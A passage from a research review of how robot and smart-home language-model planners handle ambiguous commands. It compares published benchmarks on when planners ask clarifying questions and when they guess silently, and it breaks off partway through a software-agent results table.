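Their remedy, task-oriented context cognition (TOCC), has the language model first rewrite the command clearly, then plan from that version. With standard dialogue, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's object errors from 53.9% to 40.1% at the implicit level. Average success rose by 6.5%, while the time per planning step rose from 474 to 598 milliseconds. So some of the wrong objects came from references that the model could work out as a separate task.

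TOCC still picks one reading when the dialogue leaves the command ambiguous. But if the robot read the rewritten command aloud before moving, it would be stating its assumption.

### Looking around the room

Some references become clear once the robot checks what is in the room. If someone asks it to pick up "the clothes" from the floor, it has to find out which objects there are clothes. *HELP* does this with separate calls to a language model. One call turns the command into a search term, here "clothes", and looks it up in a stored map of the home or in the current camera view. A high-level planner uses the resulting list of objects to write subtasks such as "Pick up the shirt" and "Pick up the jeans". A low-level planner turns each subtask into function calls.

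The lookup works here because the user wants all the clothes. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two, the same search returns both, with no reason to prefer either. The robot in the main experiments can query its memory but can't ask the user, because its only three skills are moving, picking up and putting down.

HELP can also leave a choice to the robot's lower-level software. If an object's location is unknown, HELP writes "unspecified" in the plan, and the robot applies its own rule, such as taking the nearest one. Under that rule, distance determines which cup the robot moves, as in LoTa-Bench's simulators.

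The HELP team tested the planner on commands with ambiguous references, on ALFRED tasks, and on a real robot that sorted household items. Tests like these can show whether looking things up helps a robot find what the user described. A test can show whether the robot picks the right one of several matching objects only if the user has a particular one in mind.

### One cup out of five

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) built such a test, Ask-to-Act, in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*. In their example, the command is "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The home contains two red cups, a white one and two green ones, and the user wants a particular green cup. Nothing in the command or the room indicates which one.

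The robot explores a simulated home. At each step, it either chooses one of 116 skills, such as `pick(apple)` and `navigate(coffee table)`, or asks a question. The simulator supplies ready-made movements, whereas in KnowNo's kitchen trials the physical arm caused some of the failures. Depending on the task, the objects differ in appearance, location, size, or a combination of these.

A language model plays the user. It receives a description of the home and knows which object the user wants, but it answers only yes or no. The robot can ask only three types of question:

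- Is it the red cup?
- Is it on the kitchen counter?
- Is it the large one?

These limits let the team score questions automatically. They also inflate the number of questions, since a real user could answer "Which cup?" with "the green one on the counter" and identify the cup in one reply.

The team trained a small model, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters, which takes camera images and text as input. They used reinforcement learning, running the model in the simulator for 50 million steps and rewarding useful behaviour. The reward at each step is

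$$r_t = 10\,S_t + 2.5\,G_t + r_3\,Q_t - 0.05\,B_t - 0.01$$

Each capital letter is 1 if something happened at that step and 0 otherwise:

- $S_t$: the robot completed the task
- $G_t$: it reached a subgoal, such as picking up the right cup
- $Q_t$: it asked a question that helped to identify the object
- $B_t$: it asked more questions than its budget allowed

The budget is normally *K*, the minimum number of questions needed. The rewards for useful questions add up to 1, so each is worth a third of a point if a task needs three. Before training, the Llama 3 language model used a complete description of the home to generate the subgoals and the best sequences of questions.

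The formula penalizes unnecessary questions only lightly. One question over the budget subtracts 0.05 points, and the extra step subtracts another 0.01. Training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so delaying the 10 points for success reduces the reward by up to 0.10 more. The total is about 0.16 points, so an extra question is worth asking under this formula if it raises the chance of success by roughly 1.6 percentage points, though a tired user might value an interruption differently.

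### What GPT-4o and the trained model did

Ramrakhya and colleagues used two test sets. "Unseen scenes" has new arrangements of furniture and objects. "Unseen tasks" also has new kinds of ambiguity, which need more questions to resolve than those in the training tasks. In the table, the question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed. Each cell lists the result for unseen scenes first.

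| System | What it receives | Success | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | full text description of the home | 56.1% / 47.3% | 3.2 / 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | full text description of the home | 96.2% / 94.7% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | text description of what it has explored | 61.8% / 49.2% | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | camera images | 25.2% / 19.8% | 1.9 / 1.1 |
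| LLaVA, trained on demonstrations | camera images | 48.2% / 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| LLaVA, reinforcement learning | camera images | 89.8% / 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, asked about three times as many questions as necessary in the unseen scenes, even without worked examples and with a complete description of the home. Its prompt allowed questions. With camera images, it still asked 1.9 times the minimum but failed about three times in four. The drop from 96.2% to 61.8% when the description covered only what the robot had explored suggests that much of the difficulty was finding out what was in the home.

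The question ratio is an average, so it can't be used to count the tasks that ended in a silent guess. A ratio of 1.9 could mean that GPT-4o asked nearly twice as many questions as needed in every home, or four times as many in some and none in others. The ratio of 0.8 for the model trained on demonstrations is a little more informative, because an average below 1 means that in some tasks the model asked fewer questions than it needed to identify the object. In those tasks, it must have guessed among the remaining cups or failed to finish.

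The test has no clear commands either, so it can't show whether the questions depended on the ambiguity.

An early version of the paper reports that the trained model's success rate exceeds "all baselines" by 40.3% for unseen scenes and 19.1% for unseen tasks. The table doesn't support those figures. It shows the trained model ahead of the same model trained on demonstrations by 41.6 and 31.1 percentage points, and ahead of the best GPT-4o system without a complete description by 28.0 and 16.0 points. GPT-4o with examples and a full description, which is also a baseline, did better than the trained model on both sets.

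A smaller margin, 10.4 to 16.5%, is also cited for this study. In the early results, no baseline trails by 10.4 points on one test set and 16.5 on the other, in either success rate or the paper's efficiency score. This margin presumably comes from revised results and so doesn't apply to the success rates above.

The efficiency score combines success with the number of questions:

$$\mathrm{ARS} = \frac{\text{success}}{1 + |q_{\text{relevant}} - K| + q_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

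Success is 1 or 0, and the *q* terms count relevant and irrelevant questions. If a task needs two questions, a robot that asks none and happens to bring the right cup scores 1/3. A robot that asks both, adds two pointless ones and brings the right cup also scores 1/3. The score therefore penalizes a lucky silent guess as much as two needless questions, whereas Derner's penalty for acting on an ambiguous command is five times the penalty for a needless question.

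### A policy with no way to ask

Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained the same model without the option to ask. They compared it with a baseline that picks a random object of the right type and then follows a perfect plan.

| System | Unseen scenes | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random object, perfect plan | 37.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained without questions | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Trained with questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

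The model that couldn't ask questions did slightly worse than random choice, which is about as well as it could do because nothing in the home indicated which cup the user wanted. Training can improve a robot's search and movements but can't supply a fact that only the user has. Allowing questions raised success by 56 percentage points in unseen scenes and 43 in unseen tasks.

These gains apply to homes where every candidate is equally likely, as the drawers were in KnowNo's kitchen trials. The efficiency scores for the silent model are also doubtful. The model asks no questions, so if every task needs at least one, its score can't exceed half its success rate. In unseen scenes that limit is 16.9, but Ramrakhya and colleagues report 25.7. Either some tasks needed no questions or the published score doesn't follow the formula.

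Being able to ask questions wasn't enough by itself. When the team rewarded only final success, the model never completed a task and never asked a question. When they rewarded subgoals but not useful questions, it asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions in unseen scenes and succeeded only 34.9% of the time, about as often as the model that couldn't ask. Either its questions didn't get the information it needed, or it didn't use the answers.

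A vision-language-action model maps camera images and a command directly to robot motion. Like SayCan, a model that outputs only motion can't produce a clarifying question. If there are three mugs and someone says "give me the mug," it can reach for one of them or fail to hand over any.

In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) want robots to work with people and adapt their actions to human feedback instead of passively carrying out instructions. Their abstract calls the usual pattern "Listen-and-Act", in which the model assumes that the instruction is clear and executes it. Their proposed system combines multi-turn dialogue with direct control of the robot's movements. Ramrakhya and colleagues' model instead chooses among ready-made skills, so their results show how questions help in choosing the right object, but not whether a model can both keep up a dialogue and control an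 arm.

### "Tidy the desk up"

A request to tidy a desk requires more guessing than the cup command, which leaves only one object unspecified. The robot must decide where almost everything on the desk should go. Ten objects that could each stay, go in a drawer or go in the bin have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible arrangements. Many would be fine, but the user will mind if the robot throws away the wrong piece of paper. Asking about each object would take longer than tidying the desk by hand.

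Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues address such requests in *CLARA: A Cognitively-Driven Clarification Framework for Grounding Ambiguous Requests*, based on work they did in early 2025. Their system shares only its acronym with Park and colleagues' CLARA from 2023, which compares 15 plans to detect uncertainty. In the newer system, a chatbot built on Llama 3.2 11B uses a photograph of the scene to ask how the user wants things arranged, such as whether the books should go on the shelf or stay stacked on the table. The chatbot is instructed to ask about positions and containers and to stop once it has enough information.

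The system then edits the photograph to show the finished arrangement. It cuts out the objects, moves or removes them, fills the gaps, and uses an image generator to make the result look natural. If the user doesn't like the picture, the chatbot asks more questions. No robot carries out the arrangement. But showing such a picture before a robot starts would let the user see what it has assumed, including dozens of small choices that would be tedious to hear read aloud.

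Six participants compared this system with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went ahead without clarifying the request, and with a third version, which passed the chatbot's clarified instructions to Gemini to make the picture. They rated their agreement with two statements, among others, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | The image reflects my intention | I am satisfied with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
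| Gemini alone | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Gemini with clarified instructions | 2.97 | 3.17 |
| Complete system | 2.90 | 3.37 |

The third version is the most useful comparison because it keeps Gemini as the image generator and adds the questions. The rating for matching the user's intention more than doubled, though it still fell just short of the middle of the scale. With six participants, the small differences between the two systems that asked questions mean little.

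Bekris and colleagues also measured how similar each system's images were when they repeated the same request ten times. The average similarity was 0.92 for Gemini alone, 0.88 for Gemini with clarified instructions and 0.95 for the complete system. Clarification made Gemini's images slightly less consistent, even though people thought the images matched their wishes much better. Bekris and colleagues acknowledge that a system could be perfectly consistent by always removing everything from the desk, which few users would want.

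### Why a failure rate is not a guess rate

Two planners can complete the same share of tasks even if one guesses silently on every command and the other never does. Suppose both work in homes with two equally likely cups. The first never asks which cup the user wants. It picks the right one half the time and finishes 80% of those jobs, so it completes 40% of its tasks overall. The second always asks and always learns which cup the user wants, but it is clumsy and also completes only 40%.

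Failure rates are not a reliable measure of how often a planner guesses silently. In Ask-to-Act, the model trained without questions could only guess, and it failed on 66.3% of tasks in unseen scenes. GPT-4o with camera images failed on 74.8%, even though it asked nearly twice the minimum number of questions on average.

Comparing vague commands with clear ones removes some unrelated failures, but it measures how many failures guessing causes, not how often the robot guesses. A robot that guessed silently every time and was right nine times in ten would lose only about a tenth of its successes. In REI-Bench, part of the loss comes from references that the conversation had already made clear, so even a perfect record of the wrong objects the planners chose would mix misunderstandings with guesses.

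An experiment on silent guessing has to give the planner a working way to ask, record whether it asked or announced its choice before acting, and count the guesses that were right. The studies of executed tasks and planned rearrangements record different parts of this information.

| Study | Model | Could it ask the user? | Result or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B with SayCan | no question action described | success fell from 46.9% with named objects to 22.1% at the implicit level |
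| *HELP* | open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters | no, it searched its memory or camera view | looks up the objects that match a reference |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | GPT-4o with camera images | yes | 25.2% success, 1.9 times the minimum number of questions |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | LLaVA 0.5B, reinforcement learning | yes | 89.8% success, 2.6 times the minimum number of questions |
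| Ramrakhya and colleagues | the same model, trained without questions | no | 33.7% success, close to random choice |
| Lin and colleagues | a vision-language-action model | yes | combines dialogue with direct control of movement |
| Bekris and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | no clarification step | 1.40 out of 5 for matching the user's intention |
| Bekris and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash with a Llama 3.2 11B chatbot | yes, through the chatbot | 2.97 out of 5 for matching the user's intention |

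## How prompts and output formats change whether a planner asks

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) let the planner ask a question and receive the answer, which neither SayCan nor a running Code as Policies program could do. Their language model could write a question about the scene, the task or the user's preferences instead of a robot step. A person answered, and the system added the question and answer to the prompt before the model continued. Huang and colleagues report that the robot could ask for human feedback on ambiguous commands this way.

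The study used ready-made language models without further training, so whatever led the planner to ask was in the prompt and the loop around the model. But the set-up both allowed a question as an output and guided the model with worked examples, and either change could explain the questions.

The paper's main simulated comparison doesn't separate the two. An arm rearranged blocks and bowls while scripted modules reported which objects were there, whether the last step had worked and which parts of the job were finished. Success at putting blocks in matching bowls rose from 56% with object reports alone to 82% when the planner also received progress reports. Nobody answered questions in those runs, so the gain came from feedback about the robot's own progress.

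### Four versions of the cup prompt

A designer can encourage questions in at least four ways, and most systems combine several. The example prompts below show the cup command under each approach.

```text
A QUESTION IS ALLOWED
Scene: blue cup, white cup, cupboard, dishwasher.
Actions: pick, place, done, ask (returns the user's answer).
Command: put the cup away.
Write the next action.
```

A prompt can include an example of the planner asking a question. In one such prompt, the scene contains a blue cup, a white cup, a cupboard and a dishwasher, and the available actions are pick, place, done and ask, which returns the user's answer. The example says that if the scene has a red book and a green book and the command is "bring me the book", the planner should write `ask("The red or the green one?")`. The prompt then gives the command "put the cup away", without specifying which cup or where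 to put it, and tells the planner to write the next action.

A prompt can require the planner to check for missing information before it writes the next action. In one example, the scene contains a blue cup, a white cup, a cupboard and a dishwasher, and the command is "put the cup away." The planner can pick, place, ask or declare itself done, and asking returns the user's answer. The prompt tells it to check whether the command leaves out anything it needs to know, then write the next action.

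THE MODEL MUST LIST WHAT IS OPEN
Scene: blue cup, white cup, cupboard, dishwasher.
Actions: pick, place, done, ask (returns the user's answer).
Command: put the cup away.
List every choice the command leaves open, or write "none".
Then write the next action.
```

All four prompts include `ask`, since an example or a check can't lead to a question if the planner has no way to ask one. Deleting `ask` from the first prompt would test the effect of permission to ask, and comparing each of the other prompts with the first would test the effect of the lines it adds.

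The effects may differ. A prompt whose only example is a question might teach the model to ask about everything, so a designer would probably want to include an example of a clear command too. The check may not appear in the output, while the list makes the model write about the open choices before it acts. Language models continue from what they have written, so the list could influence the action. But a planner could still list "which cup" as an open choice and then pick up the blue one without asking.

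### Allowing a question and requesting one

A prompt can allow questions without mentioning them. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robot planners hold back when they should. Its planner prompt lists vision and manipulation as the robot's capabilities and tells the model to respond as a robot attempting the task, but the model can still write a question as ordinary text. A second model grades each response as "Act" or "Abstain". Requests for clarification and refusals both count as abstaining, so the score doesn't measure how often the planner asks.

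Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, compared prompts that did and didn't request questions, using classical planning puzzles instead of household commands. In each puzzle, the user had goals beyond the stated ones, and the model received the user's intended plan, which contained clues to the unstated goals. None of the four models asked anything when told only to name all the user's goals. When three of them were told to ask questions, Gemma 4 26B averaged two, Qwen3.5 27B four and Mistral Small 24B six.

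The second prompt existed only to produce questions, so the increase shows that the models could write them when told to, but it doesn't show that they could tell when a question was needed. Every puzzle had hidden goals, so there is also no data on how often the models ask when a command is clear.

The answers, which came from a DeepSeek model playing the user, had mixed effects. With one wording of the prompt, Gemma's share of completely correct goal lists for block-stacking rose from 13% to 42%. On puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen's share fell from 52% to 37%. Both models also added unwanted goals more often after the exchange. The share of responses with unwanted goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. For a household robot, an unwanted goal would be an extra job that nobody requested. Some of the worse results may be due to the simulated user, which sometimes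 gave false or misleading answers.

In other systems, a separate component decides whether to ask before the model writes a question. A question-writing prompt in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) states that the instruction is ambiguous, lists the options and requests a single question. *Take That for Me* (2025) first tries to work out which object a phrase such as "that" refers to, and has a language model write a question only if this fails. Counting the questions in such systems measures the component that triggers them, not whether the question-writing model would have noticed the ambiguity.

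### Checking a plan that already exists

Hori, Suzuki and Ogata (2023), in *Interactively Robot Action Planning with Uncertainty Analysis and Active Questioning*, instructed GPT-4 (the version of March 2023) to repeat three steps:

1. Write a plan for the robot.
2. Analyse which elements the plan lacks for the robot to work, or write "none".
3. Ask the user for the missing information, then revise the plan.

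Given the commands "Make scrambled egg" and "Cut carrots" three times each, GPT-4 asked an average of about 2.7 questions for both. Some of the questions were useful. When the user answered that the eggs were in the refrigerator, GPT-4 added steps for opening and closing it. When the user gave a cooking time of two minutes, it added a field for time to the plan.

GPT-4 also asked what type of egg to use, which Hori and colleagues consider unimportant for ordinary scrambled eggs. The final plan they show still didn't specify the number of eggs, the heat or the seasoning. With the same prompt, GPT-4 sometimes responded to a command to cut carrots by planning a salad without confirming this with the user.

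The planner may have chosen the salad because the check comes after planning. The check covers what the robot needs to carry out the plan, and a salad plan can be complete even though nobody wanted a salad. Similarly, a plan that starts with "pick up the blue cup" has no gap to suggest that the user might have meant the white one. Checking the command before planning might catch both mistakes, but Hori and colleagues didn't compare the two orders.

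The study also didn't test the planner without the check. It compared the first plan with the final one, which shows that answers improved the plan but doesn't show what caused the questions. The prompt also contained worked examples and explicitly allowed questions, so three of the four changes were introduced together. Detailed versions of both commands were used only to compare plans, so we don't know how often the planner asks questions about clear commands.

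### Checking the command before planning

Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, put the check first. Their system handles instructions that arrive while a robot is busy with another task. A language model examines each action in the new instruction and checks two things: whether it matches exactly one of the robot's skills, and whether the instruction or the scene settles where the action should happen. If either is unclear, the system must ask instead of filling the gap itself:

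$$(q_t, O_t) = F_{\text{clarify}}(u_t, A, L_t, E_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the instruction, $A$ the list of skills, $L_t$ the known locations and $E_t$ the current scene. The output is a question $q_t$ with a short list of possible answers $O_t$. After the user replies, the model rewrites the instruction to include the missing details and starts planning.

The check as defined covers actions and locations, but not which object the user means. "Put the cup in the kitchen cupboard" matches one skill and names the place. If a blue cup and a white cup are both on the kitchen counter, the command could pass the check and the robot could choose one without asking.

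Zhang and colleagues tested CIRRA on 120 written household episodes. The right response in each was to ask a question, interrupt the current task, combine it with the new task, or queue the new task. Asking was right in 21 episodes, including "Put my cup away too." In nine of those 21, it was right because of a rule that vague destinations never identify a room. Under that rule, "The kitchen recycling goes out too" requires a question, though many households would find one annoying.

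In this test, SayCan always adds the new instruction to the end of the queue, without calling a language model. It gets 39.2% of the episodes right, exactly the 47 in which queueing is correct. It misses all 21 in which it should ask, entirely because its interface has no question output. Allowing questions doesn't guarantee a good result. Memory-agent, a planner with explicit rules for asking when uncertain, scored 42.5%, but that figure combines questions with scheduling decisions.

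CIRRA, using the language model Qwen3-8B, chose the right response in 74.2% of the episodes. Zhang and colleagues report that most of its 31 errors ended in a question instead of a wrong action. Those questions were needless, because asking when a question was needed would have counted as correct. CIRRA therefore asked about between 16 and 31 of the 99 instructions that needed no question (16% to 31%).

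Its rate on the other 21 is less certain. Ten of them are in the waste-handling category, where CIRRA made one error in 20 episodes, so it asked in at least nine of the ten. The scores for the other categories don't show how many of the remaining 11 it asked about.

Most of the errors began when Qwen3-8B turned the instruction into a structured task. When the researchers supplied the correct structure, CIRRA got all 120 episodes right. A strict rule to ask about every gap prevents some silent guesses, but it also makes the planner ask needless questions when the model misreads an instruction.

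Zhang and colleagues removed only one component, a separate judge that looks for conflicts between the new task and the current one. Without it, the score fell to 72.5%. They didn't test a version without the ambiguity check, so its contribution is unmeasured. The trials on a physical robot didn't include ambiguous instructions.

### Keeping a list of uncertainties

In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) require the planner to keep a written record of what it doesn't know. Their system, CLUE, uses GPT-5.1 to direct a four-legged robot through unfamiliar places. At each step, the model writes down the goal, what it has confirmed, what it suspects or has ruled out, and which uncertainties remain. It selects the next action in the same call.

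The list of available actions leads the robot to look around. The six actions are going somewhere, inspecting something, grasping, placing, searching its map and giving a final answer, which ends the task. None of them lets the robot ask a person a question and wait for the reply. If the command is to find a barrel with hazardous contents, the robot can visit each barrel, remove a tarpaulin and read the label underneath.

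This works if the robot can see the missing information once it looks in the right place, as Ravichandran and colleagues assume. Inspecting two clean cups, however, won't show which one the user wants. CLUE could correctly list that choice as uncertain, but without an action for asking, it would have to guess or give up.

CLUE completed 13 of 15 tasks, each tried once. A planner with step-by-step instructions completed 14, and one that had the same map and actions but planned everything in advance completed three. CLUE's large lead over the planner that worked in advance reflects inspection and replanning as well as its list of uncertainties. The only ablation removed a suggested route between places to inspect. Without that route, GPT-5.1 chose paths more than 1.5 times as long when there were six or more stops. The ablation kept the list, so the list's effect is plausible but untested.

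### An ablation without ambiguous instructions

Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, did compare versions of a planner with and without a question-asking agent. Their dataset has 258 Persian instructions, each with a photograph of a home or office. The planner, Gemma 3 27B, writes a plan from the instruction and the photograph. They built eight versions by adding three components in different combinations:

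- retrieval, which puts similar instructions and their plans in the prompt
- step-by-step prompting, which tells the model to reason about the scene before it plans
- a question-asking agent, which checks the instruction against the photograph, asks a simulated user about anything unclear and rewrites the instruction

The ablation compared all eight versions on 39 validation cases, 37 of them ordinary instructions and two impossible to carry out. None was ambiguous, so the results can't show that any component reduces guessing.

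The plan score runs from 0 to 1 and measures similarity to a reference plan. With English prompts, adding one retrieved example raised the score from 0.341 to 0.516, a statistically significant gain. Adding the question-asking agent to a version with three retrieved examples changed the score from 0.535 to 0.554 in English and from 0.527 to 0.526 in Persian, and neither change was significant. Pourasghari and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can show only whether the agent measurably harms plans for clear instructions. The same cases could have been used to count needless questions, but the published comparison includes only plan scores.

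The final test set has 99 cases, six of them ambiguous. A version with all three components scored 0.524, compared with 0.376 for the planner alone. Six cases can change an average over 99 cases by at most 6/99, or about 0.06, so more than half of the 0.148 gain came from instructions that weren't labelled ambiguous. The test set results include neither separate scores for the six ambiguous cases nor a version with retrieval but no question-asking agent, so those six cases add no usable evidence about whether asking reduces guesses.

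The team's inspection of the 12 lowest-scoring outputs from that version is more useful. In five of them, the agent asked a reasonable question, such as which of two keyboards the user meant. The simulated user could answer only from the dataset's notes, which didn't cover the question, so it replied "don't know". After three rounds, the planner picked an object anyway. These runs would count towards a help rate even though each ended in a silent guess. In another case, the agent also failed to settle which of two objects the user meant, and the planner refused the task.

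A real user could usually say which keyboard to use. *OntoPlan* (2026) compares a fixed automatic reply with a user's own answers on ten ambiguous instructions. When told to put coffee cups back "where they originally were" after guests had left, the planner asked where that was. It reached the goal when the user named the kitchen, but not when it received the automatic reply. Because all ten instructions were ambiguous, the comparison doesn't show how often the planner asks about clear commands.

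### Which effects experiments have isolated

| Change | Closest evidence | Isolated? | Questions about clear commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing a question | SayCan in the test by Zhang and colleagues | yes, by design: without the option it misses all 21 needed questions | none possible |
| Showing examples of asking | Huang and colleagues | no, the system also allows questions | no rate available |
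| Requesting questions | Sikes and Sreedharan | partly: from none to an average of two to six, with a prompt meant only to produce questions | no clear cases |
| Checking for missing information | Hori and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues | no version without the check | unknown for Hori's planner, 16–31% for CIRRA |
| Listing uncertainties | Ravichandran and colleagues | no version without the list | none possible |

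Two smaller prompt changes, the phrase about ambiguity in CLARA and the single-action prompts on AmbiK, were tested separately, but neither test reported how the change affected the number of questions.

The paired commands from Ivanova and colleagues would suit the missing experiment. Someone could run the four cup prompts on the preference pairs and count the planner's questions separately for "a mug" and "a ceramic mug".

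## Whether larger or reasoning-trained models guess less

Designers would have less need for special prompts and checks if newer language models asked about missing details on their own. But a newer model usually differs from an older one in several ways at once. It may be larger, with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It may have had more instruction tuning, often followed by training on human approval, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. It may also be reasoning-trained, which means it works through intermediate steps before it answers.

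Each change could make a planner guess less about the two cups, or more.

| Change | How it could reduce guessing | How it could increase guessing |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | The model knows more places where a cup might go, so more readings occur to it | The model has learned the most common habit more firmly and heads for the cupboard |
| Instruction tuning and training on approval | The training examples may include good questions | Raters may prefer a confident answer to a question, which makes the model surer than it should be |
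| Reasoning before answering | The model writes that there are two cups and notices the gap | The model writes a justification for taking the blue cup and then takes it |

These are all hypotheses. To test one, an experimenter needs two versions of a planner that differ only in the factor in question, the same prompt for both, and a working way for the planner to ask the user for clarification.

The older robot studies don't test whether size or training alone changes how often a planner guesses. KnowNo comes closest by comparing PaLM-2L with and without instruction tuning, but a fixed cut-off determined when the robot asked. The models compared in CLARA and on AmbiK differ in more than size, and none was reasoning-trained. The newer studies of smart homes and software agents don't vary instruction tuning on its own either, so its effect on a planner's own tendency to ask is still an open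 question.

### Vague requests in a smart home

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tests language models that control lights, air conditioners, ovens and other devices in simulated homes. The requests are the kind people make at home, though no robot arm is involved. Of the 1,100 tasks, 150 begin with a vague request. Some are complaints ("The room is too dark"), some mention an activity ("I am going to rest for a while"), and others leave out a detail ("Use the oven to heat up my lunch"). For the oven request, the model should ask how long, then start the oven once the user answers "five minutes".

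The prompt tells the model to act if the context identifies one device, function and setting, and to ask if several interpretations are reasonable or something essential is missing. It also includes an example question. A model that acts on a vague request has therefore not followed an instruction to ask. GPT-5 judges whether each question was reasonable and necessary, and the simulator checks the final state of the devices. People agreed with 98% of GPT-5's judgments in a sample of 200.

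Each model worked in two formats. In the one-shot format, it received a full description of the home and responded directly. In the tool format, it received only lists of rooms and devices and had to look up everything else. The table gives success rates on the vague requests and, for comparison, on 150 fully specified commands for a single device.

| Model | Vague, one-shot | Vague, tools | Specified, one-shot | Specified, tools |
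|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.7% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.3% | 69.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 51.3% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.7% | 52.0% | 81.3% | 57.3% |
| GLM-5 | 49.3% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.3% | 86.0% | 80.7% | 89.3% |
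| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 63.3% | 84.7% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.7% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 93.3% |

Four steps in the table go from a smaller model to a larger one of the same generation, assuming GPT-5.4 is larger than GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini Pro is larger than Gemini Flash. In the one-shot format, success on vague requests rose at every step, by 2.6 to 29.4 percentage points. In the tool format, it rose at two steps and fell slightly at the other two. GPT-5.4 solved two fewer vague tasks than GPT-5.4 Mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

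The larger models were also better at fully specified commands. From Qwen3.5-9B to the 397B version, one-shot success rose by 29.4 points on vague commands and by 19.4 on specified ones, so much of the improvement probably comes from general competence, such as choosing the right device and writing a valid instruction for it. Vague commands gained more at three of the four steps up in size, which suggests that size may also help with vagueness in particular, but specified commands had less room to improve.

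These success rates don't separate silent guesses from other failures, such as setting the wrong lamp after a good question. For four of the models, *SMH-Bench* also counts the one-shot errors in choosing between asking and acting.

| Model | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 85 |
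| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 60 |

The first column of numbers is close to a count of silent commitments. The model sends the user a message with its actions, but in the prompt's examples that message starts with "Done", so the user learns of the choice too late to object. If all these errors came from the 150 vague requests, Sonnet 4.6 guessed on at least 31% of the requests that needed a clarifying question, and GPT-5.4 on at least 17%. The rates would be higher if context could settle some of the 150.

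Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average across all one-shot tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 the worst of these four, but DeepSeek guessed less often than Gemini. It also asked far more needless questions. Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest guesses and needless questions combined, but most of these errors were guesses. With Derner's penalties of 5 for a guess and 1 for a needless question, its total penalty is 244, compared with 185 for GPT-5.4.

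### The same model with reasoning on and off

*SMH-Bench* also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking mode on and off, which is much closer to a controlled test of reasoning. The numbers are tasks solved out of 150.

| Tasks | Format | Thinking on | Thinking off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague requests | one-shot | 98 | 84 | −14 |
| Vague requests | tools | 128 | 119 | −9 |
| Specified commands | one-shot | 119 | 92 | −27 |
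| Specified commands | tools | 131 | 121 | −10 |

Success on vague requests fell from 65.3% to 56.0% in the one-shot format and from 85.3% to 79.3% with tools. If we treat the runs as independent samples, neither drop is statistically significant at the 5% level. A task-by-task comparison of the two modes might be more sensitive, but it would require the individual results.

Even if the drops are real, they don't show that reasoning helps the model notice vagueness. Turning reasoning off lowered scores more on commands where nothing was missing, especially in the one-shot format. The average loss across all seven task categories was 18.3 points in one-shot and 7.3 with tools, both larger than the losses on vague requests.

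Another possible explanation is that reasoning helps the model find the relevant devices in a long description of the home. In the one-shot format, nearly all the loss on vague requests came from medium and large homes, which have longer descriptions. In small homes, the model solved 59 tasks with thinking and 58 without. But this wouldn't explain the results with tools, where the loss came from small homes and the score there fell from 74 to 65 out of 75.

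The published error counts for DeepSeek cover only the runs with thinking on, so we don't know whether turning it off led to more silent guesses, more needless questions, or more mistakes with devices. Both modes also use the same trained weights, so the comparison tests the effect of reasoning while answering but not the effect of reasoning training.

### Software agents and the programs around them

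Software agents offer indirect evidence, since they also receive incomplete instructions and can either ask or go ahead. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks for *AM-BENCH*, such as compiling a sales report or setting folder permissions. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the rules are ambiguous or missing. They ran five models on each version in four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's prompt, runs its tools and returns the results), repeating each combination three times for a total of 20,160 runs.

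A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking its rules. The middle two columns are averages over single runs, and the last is the share of incomplete tasks in which all three runs succeeded.

| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete instructions | Incomplete, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
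| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 23.7% | 12.3% |

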